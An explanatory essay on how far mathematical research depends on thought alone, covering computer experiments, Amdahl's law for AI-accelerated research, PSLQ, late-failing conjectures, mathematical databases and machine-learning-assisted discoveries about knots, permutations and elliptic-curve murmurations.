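# Computer experiments, proof and AI in mathematics: how far mathematical research depends on thought alone

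## Three senses in which mathematics might need only thought

Mathematics is the study of numbers, shapes and other abstract structures. Mathematicians settle its questions by proof, a chain of reasoning from agreed starting points to the statement they want to establish. A chemist needs a laboratory and an astronomer needs a telescope, but a mathematician can apparently work by thinking alone. Mathematics therefore seems the field most likely to run on thought alone, which makes it attractive to anyone who asks how fast research could go once machines supply reasoning cheaply. "Thought alone" may mean that mathematics needs no new observations of the world, that it needs no tools outside the head, or that reasoning alone sets its pace. A long calculation shows how these claims differ, because it needs no new observations but may need a computer, whose speed may then limit the pace of the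 work.

### From a pattern to a proof

The first odd number is 1, the first two odd numbers add up to 4, the first three to 9 and the first four to 16. These totals are all square numbers. NRICH's *Adding Odd Numbers*, an exercise for schools, leads pupils from sums like these to a prediction for the first 100 odd numbers (10,000, if the pattern holds) and then to the general statement that the first n odd numbers add up to n².

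At this stage the general statement is a conjecture, a claim that somebody has reason to believe but nobody has proved. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics*, describes the usual attitude that mathematicians may not simply assume a conjecture, but can rely on it once somebody has proved it. Paseau himself argues, against the custom of the field, that mathematicians have good grounds for belief besides proof.

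A short program could carry the sums on to the millionth case. That would be a computer experiment, a calculation run to see what happens in particular cases without proving the general statement. Baker (2008), in *Experimental Mathematics*, similarly describes such work as "calculating instances of some general hypothesis", and rejects the idea that it must involve an electronic computer. An experiment can refute a conjecture by turning up a counterexample, a single case where the statement fails. For example, someone might guess that every odd number above 1 is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. The numbers 3, 5 and 7 all fit, but 9 is 3 × 3, so the guess is false.

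The odd-number sums will never produce a counterexample, but this can't be proved by having a computer add them up, because there are infinitely many cases. A long run of successes can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* gives the example of a well-known estimate, using logarithms, of how common the primes are. The estimate is too high at every number anyone has tried, but mathematicians have proved that it is too low at some much larger number.

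A proof deals with all the cases together. ThatsMaths' *Proofs without Words* (2023) proves by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Induction means showing that a statement holds in the first case and that, if it holds in one case, it also holds in the next. The first case is 1 = 1². If the first n odd numbers add up to n², then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)². The statement therefore holds for 2 because it holds for 1, then for 3 because it holds for 2, and so on without end. The same step can be drawn as a square of n² dots, which becomes the next larger square when 2n + 1 dots are added, with n along one side, n along an adjacent side and one in the corner between them.

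Neither version is a formal proof. A formal proof spells out every step in an artificial language with fixed rules of inference, so that a machine can check it line by line. Programs called proof assistants do the checking, and the one mathematicians use most is Lean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few if any published proofs have this form. Published proofs mix ordinary language with symbols and leave gaps for a competent reader to fill.

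### Evidence, means and speed

The claim about evidence is that mathematics needs no new observation of the world. Once the axioms (the agreed starting points) are in place, nobody has to observe anything to find out whether the odd-number theorem is true. Philosophers have mostly accepted this picture of mathematical method at least since Descartes. Physics, by contrast, does need new observations. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, unless it got a bigger accelerator built sooner.

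Physical experiments occasionally bear on mathematical questions. In the nineteenth century the Belgian physicist Plateau dipped wire frames into soap solution to find the surface of least area spanning each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such cases as extremely rare. Computers raise a subtler difficulty, because a person who relies on a program's output is trusting a report of what a physical machine did. Since a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, philosophers have argued over whether this makes the resulting knowledge empirical. The calculation inside the machine is still deduction, however, and does not measure anything outside mathematics.

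The claim about means is the stronger claim that mathematics needs no tool outside the head. Descartes asked for something like this when he wanted deduction to proceed by the "continuous and uninterrupted action of a mind" that sees each step clearly. Hardly any mathematics meets that standard if taken literally. Mathematicians use paper to hold intermediate results that nobody could keep in memory, and notation to make reasoning easier. A Mathematical Association of America page on the sixteenth-century mathematician Maurolycus gives his version of the odd-number theorem in words: adding up the odd numbers from 1 onwards gives the square of how many were added. Reasoning with a sentence like that takes more effort than expanding (n + 1)², which takes almost none.

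*Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) argues from cases like this that mathematicians work with the methods they have until they hit an impasse, and then someone invents a new formalism that brings the problem back within reach of a human mind. A notation is arguably in the head once someone has learned it, but that argument does not extend to computers. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025), an economist's model of how AI affects research, mentions a single large matrix from a statistical regression that Jones would need a lifetime to invert by hand and that his computer inverts in a minute.

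In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. No one has proved it, but by 2014 computers had checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. A person checking one number per second without stopping would need about 63 billion years, more than four times the age of the universe. The check is consistent with the claim about evidence, since each case is a deduction, but it contradicts the claim about means, since it needed a computer.

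In terms of speed, research is thought-bound when reasoning sets its pace and nobody has to wait for events in the physical world, such as a cell dividing or a comet returning. The Goldbach check involves no waiting of that kind, but mathematicians do have to wait for processors. If computing counts as a kind of thinking, the check is thought-bound, though very slow. But if thinking means having ideas and following arguments, the check is not thought-bound, because even the best mathematician would have to wait for the program to finish.

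AI blurs the line between reasoning and calculation, since an AI system's reasoning is itself computation and uses the same sort of chips and electricity. It still seems better to separate them when considering speed, because intelligence affects them differently. A good idea can replace a long argument with a short one. The algorithm determines how many steps a calculation takes, so intelligence can shorten it only by finding a better algorithm or a proof that makes the calculation unnecessary. Such a proof sometimes exists, but nobody can count on it in advance.

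### Amdahl's law and abundant reasoning

The claim about speed matters because Amodei asks what else would limit results if intelligence became plentiful. He borrows the question from economics, where the marginal return to an input is the extra output that a little more of it brings while everything else stays the same. For example, more pilots are of little use to an air force that has run out of planes. His list of limits includes the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too complex for anyone to untangle, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

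Waiting and missing data are near the top of that list in biology but hardly matter in pure mathematics. Jones therefore names pure mathematics, along with software design, as a field where nearly all the tasks are cognitive and a superintelligence could "seemingly multiply progress enormously". Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, divide biomedical research into nine tasks, eight of them mainly cognitive and one, carrying out the experiment, physical. From a review of reported speed-ups, they estimate that future AI could plausibly accelerate the cognitive tasks by up to 100 times and the physical one by up to 25, though the eight senior researchers they interviewed were sceptical that AI would greatly accelerate either the design or the execution of experiments.

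Making one part of a job 100 times faster does not make the whole job 100 times faster. The rule for working out the total is Amdahl's law, which goes back to an argument about computer design. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, defended work on better single processors against the plan of linking many together, since the steps that a program must take one after another would hold up all the rest. Suppose that a job takes one unit of time, that a share p of it becomes s times faster, and that the remainder goes on as before. The remainder still takes 1 − p, the improved part now takes p/s, and therefore

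speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A mathematical project might take 100 days, with people reasoning for 95 days and waiting 5 days for a computation. If machines did the reasoning 100 times faster, it would take 0.95 days. The computation would still take 5, so the project would take 5.95 days, a speed-up of about 17. If reasoning and computation took 50 days each, the same machines would cut the total only to 50.5 days, a speed-up of about 2. Even if reasoning took no time, the speed-up could not exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the original time spent reasoning. This limit is 20 for the first project and 2 for the second.

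| Share of the work that gets faster (p) | Speed-up when that share is 100 times faster | Ceiling, however fast it gets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | none |

Whether computing counts as thinking therefore has some practical importance. Someone who counts the 5 days of computation as thinking gets p = 100% and may expect the project to take one day. But relabelling the computation does not shorten it. Shortening it that much would take much faster processors, or many more of them if the job can be split up, and abundant reasoning does not supply them by itself. DeBardeleben (2026) writes in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that in pure mathematics a machine can propose a candidate, test it and use the result in its next attempt without stopping for a physical experiment, though this loop still uses up a finite supply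 of computing.

Amdahl's formula holds everything outside the improved part fixed, which is too strict for a research institution that can move money between tasks. Jones allows for such moves. If machine tasks take a third of a research budget and machines become infinitely good at them, Amdahl's formula with p = 1/3 gives a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because the money that used to pay for the machine tasks can now go to the slow ones. The limit is higher but still finite, and it depends heavily on how much of the work machines can take over. If machine tasks again start at a third of the budget, an unlimited intelligence that took over a quarter of the tasks people now do could raise the rate of progress per dollar by a factor of at most 4. If it took over 90% of them, the limit would be a factor of 225. These figures assume bottlenecks between tasks about as strong as Jones reports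 for the median scientific and technical field, where they are strong.

For mathematics, then, much depends on the last few per cent of the work, which is hard to measure beforehand because a task that took no noticeable time may start to matter once everything around it gets faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that human review became a new bottleneck as AI wrote more and more of the company's code. Checking could also become a bottleneck in mathematics, where AI systems were producing candidate results by the hundred in 2026. DeBardeleben expects formalisation (rewriting a proof in the language of a proof assistant), independent review and correction to become the limiting work.

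*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats human judgement as the part of the work that Amdahl's law leaves unimproved. In its model, some fraction of any task is new enough that a person has to think about it, and adding more AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) does not speed up that fraction. The paper also mentions a way around this limit, known as Gustafson's law, which is to use the extra capacity to take on more problems in the same time rather than to finish one fixed problem sooner. This suits mathematics rather well, since there are plenty of open problems and many can be worked on in parallel. The number of theorems proved per year could then rise steeply, even if a particular hard problem that depends on a long computation or a new idea took nearly as long as before.

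## Numerical experiments and the conjectures they suggest

Many open problems began as patterns in tables of calculated cases. In 1792 or 1793, when he was about fifteen, Carl Friedrich Gauss began counting the primes in successive blocks of a thousand numbers. He noticed that they thin out in a regular way, with about one number in every log x being prime near a number x. Here log x is the natural logarithm, which grows by about 2.3 each time x gains a digit, so about one number in 7 is prime near 1,000 and about one in 14 near a million.

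Adding up these densities gives an estimate, li(x), for π(x), the number of primes up to x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is 78,628. Below a billion, where there are nearly 51 million primes, the estimate is too high by 1,701. According to the prime number theorem, the ratio of π(x) to li(x) approaches 1 as x grows. Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved this independently in 1896, about a century after Gauss had found the pattern by counting.

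### Counting points on curves

Hales (2013), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, calls the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture the deepest ever formulated with a computer's help. It concerns elliptic curves, whose equations have the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and their rational points, where x and y are whole numbers or fractions. A curve can have finitely or infinitely many rational points. A geometric rule combines two rational points into a third, and applying it repeatedly to a finite starting set produces all of them. The rank r is the number of independent points in that set that each generate infinitely many others. It is 0 when the curve has only finitely many rational points, and it can be very hard to find.

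Between 1958 and 1962 Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer studied the problem indirectly on EDSAC II, a computer at Cambridge. They counted solutions modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainders after division by p, so there are finitely many cases to try. On the curve y² = x³ − x with p = 5, seven pairs of remainders satisfy the equation. One of them is x = 2, y = 1, because 2³ − 2 = 6 leaves the remainder 1. Mathematicians add one "point at infinity" by convention, so the count N₅ is 8. A typical count is close to p, but a curve with many rational points should tend to have more solutions.

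Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer therefore multiplied the ratios Nₚ/p for all primes p up to a bound X. *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics* (Chazottes and Monticelli, 2022) reproduces their graph for five curves y² = x³ − dx with known ranks from 0 to 4. On logarithmic paper, the data for each curve fall close to a straight line whose slope is the rank r, so the product seems to grow like C(log X)ʳ for some constant C.

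Following suggestions from Cassels and Davenport, Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer restated this law in terms of the curve's L-function, a single function built from all the counts Nₚ. In the modern version, the rank equals the number of times the L-function vanishes at the point s = 1. In a lecture quoted in *The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer Formula*, Birch said that "we have been unable to approach proofs of these relations". Miller (2010), in *Proving the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture for specific elliptic curves*, reports that the rank statement is a theorem for curves whose L-function vanishes there at most once. As of 2021, according to Chazottes and Monticelli, mathematicians had proved only special cases. The original product law is a stronger claim. *Towards the Deep Riemann Hypothesis for GLₙ* (2022) explains that it would also imply a version of the Riemann hypothesis for the curve,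 which the EDSAC experiments were not meant to test. Researchers were still finding patterns in such counts sixty years later, including the waves they named murmurations.

It is hard to know whether mathematicians would have reached conjectures like these without a machine, but in one case they did. In 1962 and 1963 Sato, Nagashima and Namba used a Hitachi computer to study how the counts for a fixed elliptic curve scatter around p + 1, and found that a simple formula fitted the data. Hales notes that John Tate arrived at the same conjecture independently, without a computer. The theory of how simple formulas become chaotic when applied repeatedly points the other way. Oscar Lanford, who proved many of its early conjectures, remarked that its methods were mostly elementary and that people could have developed it long before, if anyone had suspected there was something to study.

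### Finding formulas with PSLQ

Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer spotted their pattern by eye, but a computer can also help find patterns. Suppose someone has calculated 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … as 1.644934… and suspects a connection with π. An integer relation algorithm takes real numbers x₁, …, xₙ at high precision and looks for integers a₁, …, aₙ, not all zero, for which a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ = 0. Given this sum and π² = 9.869604…, it returns 6 and −1, since the sum equals π²/6.

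PSLQ is one of the most widely used algorithms of this kind. For two inputs, Euclid solved the problem by subtracting the smaller number from the larger as often as it fits, then repeating the step with the smaller number and the remainder. With more inputs it is less obvious what to subtract from what, so PSLQ uses a matrix, or table of numbers, to decide. Bailey and Broadhurst describe the steps in *Parallel Integer Relation Detection*. In each round the program uses the matrix to choose two neighbouring entries in the list and swaps them. It then updates the matrix and subtracts whole-number multiples of some entries from others. A second matrix records these moves, which shows at every stage which whole-number combination of the original inputs each entry represents, apart from an overall scaling.

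The entries shrink slowly and at roughly the same rate. If there is a relation, one entry suddenly drops to about the smallest size the working precision can distinguish from zero, and the program reads the coefficients off its record. If no entry drops this way, the run still gives a bound below which no relation exists.

A drop to nearly zero is weak evidence of a relation unless the inputs have enough digits. With n inputs of ordinary size and coefficients of up to d digits, there are about 10ⁿᵈ possible combinations. Their totals spread over a range about 10ᵈ wide, so neighbouring totals are about 10ᵈ/10ⁿᵈ apart, and some combination will come that close to zero by chance. To tell a true relation from a chance one, the program must compute each total with an error smaller than this spacing. Multiplying an input by a d-digit coefficient multiplies its error by up to 10ᵈ, so the error in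 the inputs has to be smaller than 1/10ⁿᵈ, which requires about n × d digits.

Finding an integer relation among ten inputs with six-digit coefficients requires at least 60 digits of precision, whereas ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16. Bailey and Broadhurst found that the PSLQ algorithm usually needs only about 15% more than the minimum. The largest successful runs mentioned in *The PSLQ Algorithm for Empirical Data* (2017) used 64,000 digits. *The Ramanujan Library* (2024) describes an automated search for relations between constants that uses the same reasoning to filter candidates. It divides the precision of the inputs by the total length of the coefficients. A relation with a ratio near 1 is probably a coincidence, while the ratio for a true relation keeps growing as the precision increases.

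The best-known discovery made with PSLQ is a formula for π. David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe wanted to calculate a distant binary digit of π without calculating all the digits before it. According to Hales, they realised that they would need a series with powers of 2 in its denominators, did not know of one, and made a computer search. Their search found what is now the BBP formula, named after their initials:

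π = Σ (1/16ᵏ) × [4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The first term, with k = 0, is 4 − 1/2 − 1/5 − 1/6 = 3.1333…. The second adds 0.0081, which brings the total to 3.1414, and the third brings it to 3.14159.

A program can find a distant base-16 digit by multiplying the series by a power of 16, which moves that digit to just after the point, and discarding the integer part. For most terms, it then needs only the remainder when a power of 16 is divided by a fairly small number, and it can compute that remainder quickly. Bailey and Broadhurst reported that a personal computer of the late 1990s could produce the millionth digit in about a minute. PSLQ had supplied only strong numerical evidence for the formula, which its discoverers then proved.

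Searches that find nothing can also help. The sums of 1/k², 1/k³ and 1/k⁴ over all positive whole numbers k are each a simple fraction times a similar series that converges faster, so people guessed that the sum of 1/k⁵ would follow the same pattern. A search with PSLQ showed that if the ratio of the two series for 1/k⁵ solves a polynomial equation of degree 25 or less with whole-number coefficients, the combined size of those coefficients must exceed 2 × 10³⁷. This made a simple one-term formula look very unlikely, and mathematicians later found formulas with several terms.

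### Patterns that fail late

Agreement to many digits, or over many cases, can still mislead. The integral of sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity is π/2. Multiplying the function by sin(x/3)/(x/3) leaves the integral at π/2, and so does multiplying the result in turn by the same factor with 3 replaced by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. But multiplying by the factor with 15 as well makes the integral about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ less than π/2, a difference too small to show on a calculator with ten decimal places.

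David and Jonathan Borwein, who published these integrals in 2001, explained the failure exactly. One can picture a flat plateau that extends one unit to either side of its centre. The integral depends on the height at the centre, and each new factor smooths the plateau by averaging over a window that reaches 1/3, 1/5 and so on to either side. The smoothing works inward from the edges and changes the height at the centre only when the fractions add up to more than 1. The sum 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/13 is 0.955, and adding 1/15 brings it to 1.022.

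Some patterns in number theory last much longer. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit from 2 onwards, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). The smallest counterexample is 906,150,257. The Mertens conjecture concerns a similar running total, which skips every number divisible by the square of a prime. Each remaining number adds 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. The conjecture was that the total up to n lies between −√n and √n for every n above 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 without identifying an n at which it fails. Greg Hurst later calculated the total for every n up to 10¹⁶ and found no counterexample.

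The most famous late failure involves Gauss's estimate of the number of primes, which is too high at first but later becomes too low. Büthe's calculations, cited in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10¹²* (Platt and Trudgian, 2020), put the first exception beyond 10¹⁹. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the first switch comes before 10^(10^(10^34)), a bound that became known as Skewes's number. Other mathematicians have since lowered the bound to about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

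These patterns fail so late because of the Riemann zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. In 1859 Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Each zero of the function (a point where it equals 0), apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, contributes a wave to the error in Gauss's estimate. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2, which would keep the waves as small as they can be.

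The estimate has a built-in lead over the true count, and the waves have to overcome it. If the lead is 1, the three tallest waves have heights of 0.14, 0.10 and 0.08, so about twenty waves would have to peak together just to cancel it, which seldom happens. The waves repeat with log x rather than with x, so searching ten times as far in log x means raising x to its tenth power. The checks reach 10¹⁹, where log x is only 44. At the first known swap it is about 728, so the checks have covered about 6% of the distance in log x. The totals of Pólya and Mertens are made up of similar waves.

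### Whether numerical evidence justifies belief

Jonathan Borwein and David Bailey have argued for the importance of experimental mathematics, and one of their own experiments shows how far a conjecture can go beyond the evidence for it. They conjecture that if an irrational number, such as √2, solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, then all strings of digits of a given length occur equally often in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they calculated 10,000 digits of the square and cube roots of the whole numbers below 1,000 and ran statistical tests on them. Baker, who wrote the entry, calls this enumerative induction, or arguing from examples to a general rule.

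Gottlob Frege thought numbers were a poor subject for arguments from examples, because a number's place in the sequence affects its properties, whereas one place in space is much like another. The examples are also biased, because any number a computer can check is small compared with nearly all numbers. Baker calls a number "minute" if people can write it in ordinary decimal notation, including exponents but not exponents of exponents. Every case of Goldbach's conjecture checked so far is minute. The encyclopedia uses Skewes's number as an example of why this matters, because the best bound without assuming the Riemann hypothesis is supposedly far too large to be minute. The example seems weak, because Platt and Trudgian describe the gap between the bounds with and without the hypothesis as small.

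If Goldbach's conjecture is false, the counterexamples are most likely to be among the smallest even numbers, which people checked first. In 1894 Georg Cantor published a table showing in how many ways each even number up to 1,000 is the sum of two primes. The number of ways tends to rise as the even numbers get larger, and around 100,000 it is always at least 500. In 2024 Baker extended the argument to other conjectures about whole numbers, arguing that small numbers are more likely to be borderline cases and to combine several unusual properties.

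That reply works less well for Pólya and Mertens. A large even number breaks Goldbach's conjecture only if hundreds of possible sums all fail at once, and this gets harder as numbers grow. The Pólya and Mertens conjectures concern running totals, which can break them when enough oscillations line up, and larger numbers give more room for that to happen. So the value of a long run of successes seems to depend on what a failure would require, which takes some theory to work out. Franklin, a philosopher who has written on the probability of conjectures, also asks how evidence can make a mathematical statement merely probable when the statement, if true, could not have been false.

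Platt and Trudgian verified the Riemann hypothesis for zeros of the zeta function with imaginary part between 0 and 3 × 10¹². They calculated a version of the function that takes real values on the line with real part 1/2 and counted its sign changes, each of which reveals a zero on that line. They then compared this count with the total number of zeros in the range, on or off the line, which they found using a method of Alan Turing's. The counts agreed, so the first 12,363,153,437,138 zeros are all on the line.

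Platt and Trudgian's calculation took 7.5 million core hours, or about 850 years on a single processor core. Xavier Gourdon had covered most of the same range in 2004 with the equivalent of 525 days on one processor, but he never published the result in a peer-reviewed journal, and it is unclear how he controlled rounding errors. Platt and Trudgian sampled the function more densely and used arithmetic with proven error bounds, which made their calculation far slower but allows other mathematicians to use it in proofs.

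Such a check can settle questions even if it gives little evidence about the zeros further up. *The ternary Goldbach problem* (2015) concerns the statement that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. An earlier check by Platt, to a much lower height, guarantees that primes up to about 1.2 × 10²⁷ are close enough together that one can subtract a prime from any odd number in that range and leave an even number below 4 × 10¹⁸. The computer check of Goldbach's conjecture has already shown that this even number is the sum of two primes. A theoretical argument covers the larger odd numbers.

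The 12 trillion zeros are weaker evidence for the whole hypothesis than they might seem. The irregularities in the positions of the zeros typically grow like √(log log T) at height T, which rises only from 1.8 to 2.0 between 10¹² and 10²⁴. If a counterexample needed large irregularities, nobody could expect to find one at heights that computers can reach. Mathematicians had other reasons for believing the hypothesis, such as André Weil's proof of an analogous statement for curves over finite number systems. They had assumed it for decades and were not surprised that it was true when proof-checkers accepted a Lean proof in November 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. But the Mertens conjecture, which would have implied the Riemann hypothesis if true, is false even though it has also passed every direct numerical check so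 far.

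## Databases of mathematical objects and patterns found by machine learning

Gauss had to count his primes himself, but mathematicians can now look up many of the cases they want in public tables. The best-known example is the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Someone who has calculated 1, 2, 4, 9, 21, 51, 127 can type in these numbers and learn that they are the Motzkin numbers, which count, among other things, the ways to draw chords between points on a circle so that no two chords meet. Sloane (2023), who started the collection, recalls that mathematicians had studied this sequence since 1870 but had no table to find it in before 1973. Sloane's 1973 handbook listed 2,372 sequences, and the online version had 360,000 by 2023.

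A match in the OEIS suggests a conjecture but does not prove it. For example, joining every pair of points on a circle cuts the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces for one to five points, which matches the powers of two, but six points give at most 31 pieces, not 32. In a 2008 paper listed in *CiteBa*, the OEIS's list of acknowledgements from published papers, David Bailey and colleagues proved several identities that they had first conjectured from numerical work with the encyclopedia's help.

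### How far the entries are proved

The L-functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB) holds more complicated objects, including 3,824,372 elliptic curves. It sorts them by conductor, a whole number divisible only by the primes at which the curve degenerates. According to LMFDB, the list is complete for conductors below 500,000 and for prime conductors up to 300 million. John Cremona computed the curves with conductors below 500,000. Every elliptic curve with rational coefficients corresponds to a modular form, a type of highly symmetric function, so Cremona could list the modular forms for each conductor and work out the curves from them. The claim of completeness therefore depends on the proof of this correspondence and on the programs being correct.

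Some columns of the table are more certain than others. LMFDB's *Completeness of the collection* describes the conductors as rigorously computed. For the rank, the programs count how many times the curve's L-function vanishes at s = 1, which is certain to give the rank if the count is 0 or 1. If the table gives 4, the true count could be 2 or 4, because a numerical calculation can show that a quantity is not zero but can't show that it is exactly zero. Another column gives the predicted size of the Tate–Shafarevich group, which appears in a fuller version of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. These values are exact for curves of rank 0, but nearly all the others are decimal approximations rounded to a whole number. For ranks above 1, nobody has proved that the quantity is even a rational number.

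Knot tables have gaps as well. A knot is a closed loop in space, and tables sort knots by the smallest number of crossings needed to draw them. The program Regina comes with a census of about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings. Other programs calculate invariants, which are quantities that don't depend on how the knot is drawn. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, report that the calculation of one invariant failed for 5.2% of the knots in the census. Across their data sets, it failed more often for knots with more crossings, so the values aren't missing at random.

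### A theorem about knots

Davies and colleagues, a team from the AI company DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney, used such tables to look for relations between invariants. They illustrate their method with a table of solid shapes with flat faces, which could list each shape's number of vertices and edges, volume and surface area. Mathematicians can train a neural network to predict the number of faces from these four quantities and test it on shapes it has not seen. If it does better than chance, there may be a relation. They then measure how much a slight change in each input alters the prediction. Here the vertices and edges should matter and the volume and area should not, which narrows the search for a formula. The formula is Euler's: faces = edges − vertices + 2, or 12 − 8 + 2 = 6 for a cube. If the network fails to predict the number of faces, there may still be a relation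 that is too complicated for it to learn.

The network only makes predictions, and people have to state the conjecture and prove it. Training the network took at most several hours on a machine with one graphics processor, so computing was not the slow part. Later systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for new constructions directly.

The team tried to use geometric measurements of a knot to predict its signature, a whole number that comes from algebra. The space around most knots has a natural hyperbolic geometry, in which lengths and volumes have definite values. Nobody knew of a connection between this geometry and the signature. The network predicted the signature correctly for 78% of the knots in a test set, compared with 25% by chance, and was never off by more than 2. Almost all of its accuracy came from three numbers that describe two loops on a tube around the knot. One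 loop, the meridian, goes once around the string, and the other, the longitude, runs along it.

The mathematicians on the team combined the three numbers into one, which they called the natural slope. Someone who sets off from the meridian at right angles and walks straight along the tube will eventually meet the meridian again, having travelled one longitude minus some multiple of the meridian. That multiple is the slope. A straight-line fit using the slope alone also reached 78%. The network's contribution was to pick out three measurements from a long list, and a much simpler method could then make the predictions.

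The team then conjectured that, for some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂.

Several large data sets supported this, but it is false. The team generated about 36,000 knots from braids with repeated twists, specifically to break the conjecture, and found counterexamples among them. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, proved a corrected version:

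|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³.

Here r is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed loop. It is seldom very small, even for knots of large volume, which would explain why neither the census nor a million random knots had exposed the mistake. Testing more knots of the same sorts would probably not have helped much, so the team needed to work out what a counterexample might look like and then build some.

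### A conjecture about permutations

The same Nature paper also reports work on an older problem about permutations, the ways of reordering a list. Each suitable pair of permutations has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which carries information about symmetry. The pair also has a Bruhat interval, a network of the permutations between the two, with arrows joining those that differ by swapping two items. In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the unlabelled network determines the polynomial.

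It is hard to develop intuition about these networks, since one for lists of nine items can have 362,880 nodes. There are billions of them, mostly with simple polynomials, so the team kept only one example of each polynomial among networks of the same size. This left 24,322 for lists of nine. A neural network predicted the polynomials with reasonable accuracy. The parts of the networks that mattered most to its predictions contained unusually many swaps involving the first or last item, although its input did not include labels showing which items were swapped.

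This led the team to split each interval into a hypercube (a cube in any number of dimensions) and an interval for lists one item shorter. They proved a formula that gives the polynomial from these two parts. Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* that the formula doesn't settle the old conjecture, because finding that particular split requires the labels. So they conjectured that every split of this type gives the right answer, including those that can be found without labels. A computer confirmed this for about 3 million intervals, covering all lists of up to seven items, and for more than 130,000 intervals from lists of eight and nine items.

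Others have since taken up the idea. Barkley and Gaetz (2023), in *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals*, adapted the hypercubes to prove the old conjecture for one class of intervals. *A note on Combinatorial Invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials* (2024) offers a statement about graphs alone that would imply the whole conjecture for permutations. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) develops the same tools further and cites a paper from January 2026 that deals with only one coefficient of the polynomial. Machine learning had helped mathematicians find a good approach, but years later the proof was still unfinished.

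### Murmurations

A more surprising pattern turned up among elliptic curves. For a prime p, let Nₚ again be the count of solutions modulo p, and define

aₚ = p + 1 − Nₚ.

For about half of the remainders x, the right-hand side of the curve's equation is a square, which gives two values of y. The other remainders give none. The expected count is therefore about p solutions plus the point at infinity, and aₚ measures how far Nₚ falls short of p + 1. The curve y² = x³ − x has N₅ = 8, two more than expected, so a₅ = −2.

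Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver trained programs to predict the rank of a curve from these numbers, mainly to learn about machine learning, and the programs were more accurate than the three researchers could explain. According to the University of Westminster (2024), they asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out why. Pozdnyakov averaged aₚ over many curves of the same rank with similar conductors and plotted the average against p. In *Murmurations of elliptic curves*, He, Lee and colleagues (2022) named the resulting waves after the movements of starling flocks.

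One of their plots shows the average aₚ for 4,328 curves of rank 0 and for 5,194 of rank 1, all with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer's counts suggest that the rank 1 curves should have more points, and so a lower average aₚ. The averages start out that way, but as p grows they cross repeatedly, staying close to mirror images of each other. For larger conductors the waves stretch in proportion, so their shape depends on p divided by the conductor. The effect appears only in averages over many curves.

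Zubrilina (2023), in *Murmurations*, proved that the same thing happens for modular forms. To combine the two mirror images, Zubrilina multiplied each aₚ by the root number, which is expected to be +1 when the rank is even and −1 when it is odd. One of the averages covers forms of weight 2, the type that elliptic curves correspond to, whose level (the counterpart of the conductor) lies between X and 2X and has no repeated prime factor. If y = p/X is at most 1/4, the average approaches about 6.39√y − 11.35y. It peaks at 0.9 when p is about 8% of X and falls to 0.36 when p is a quarter of X. But very few of these forms correspond to elliptic curves, and the waves for elliptic curves have a different shape, so the theorem does not explain the original observation.

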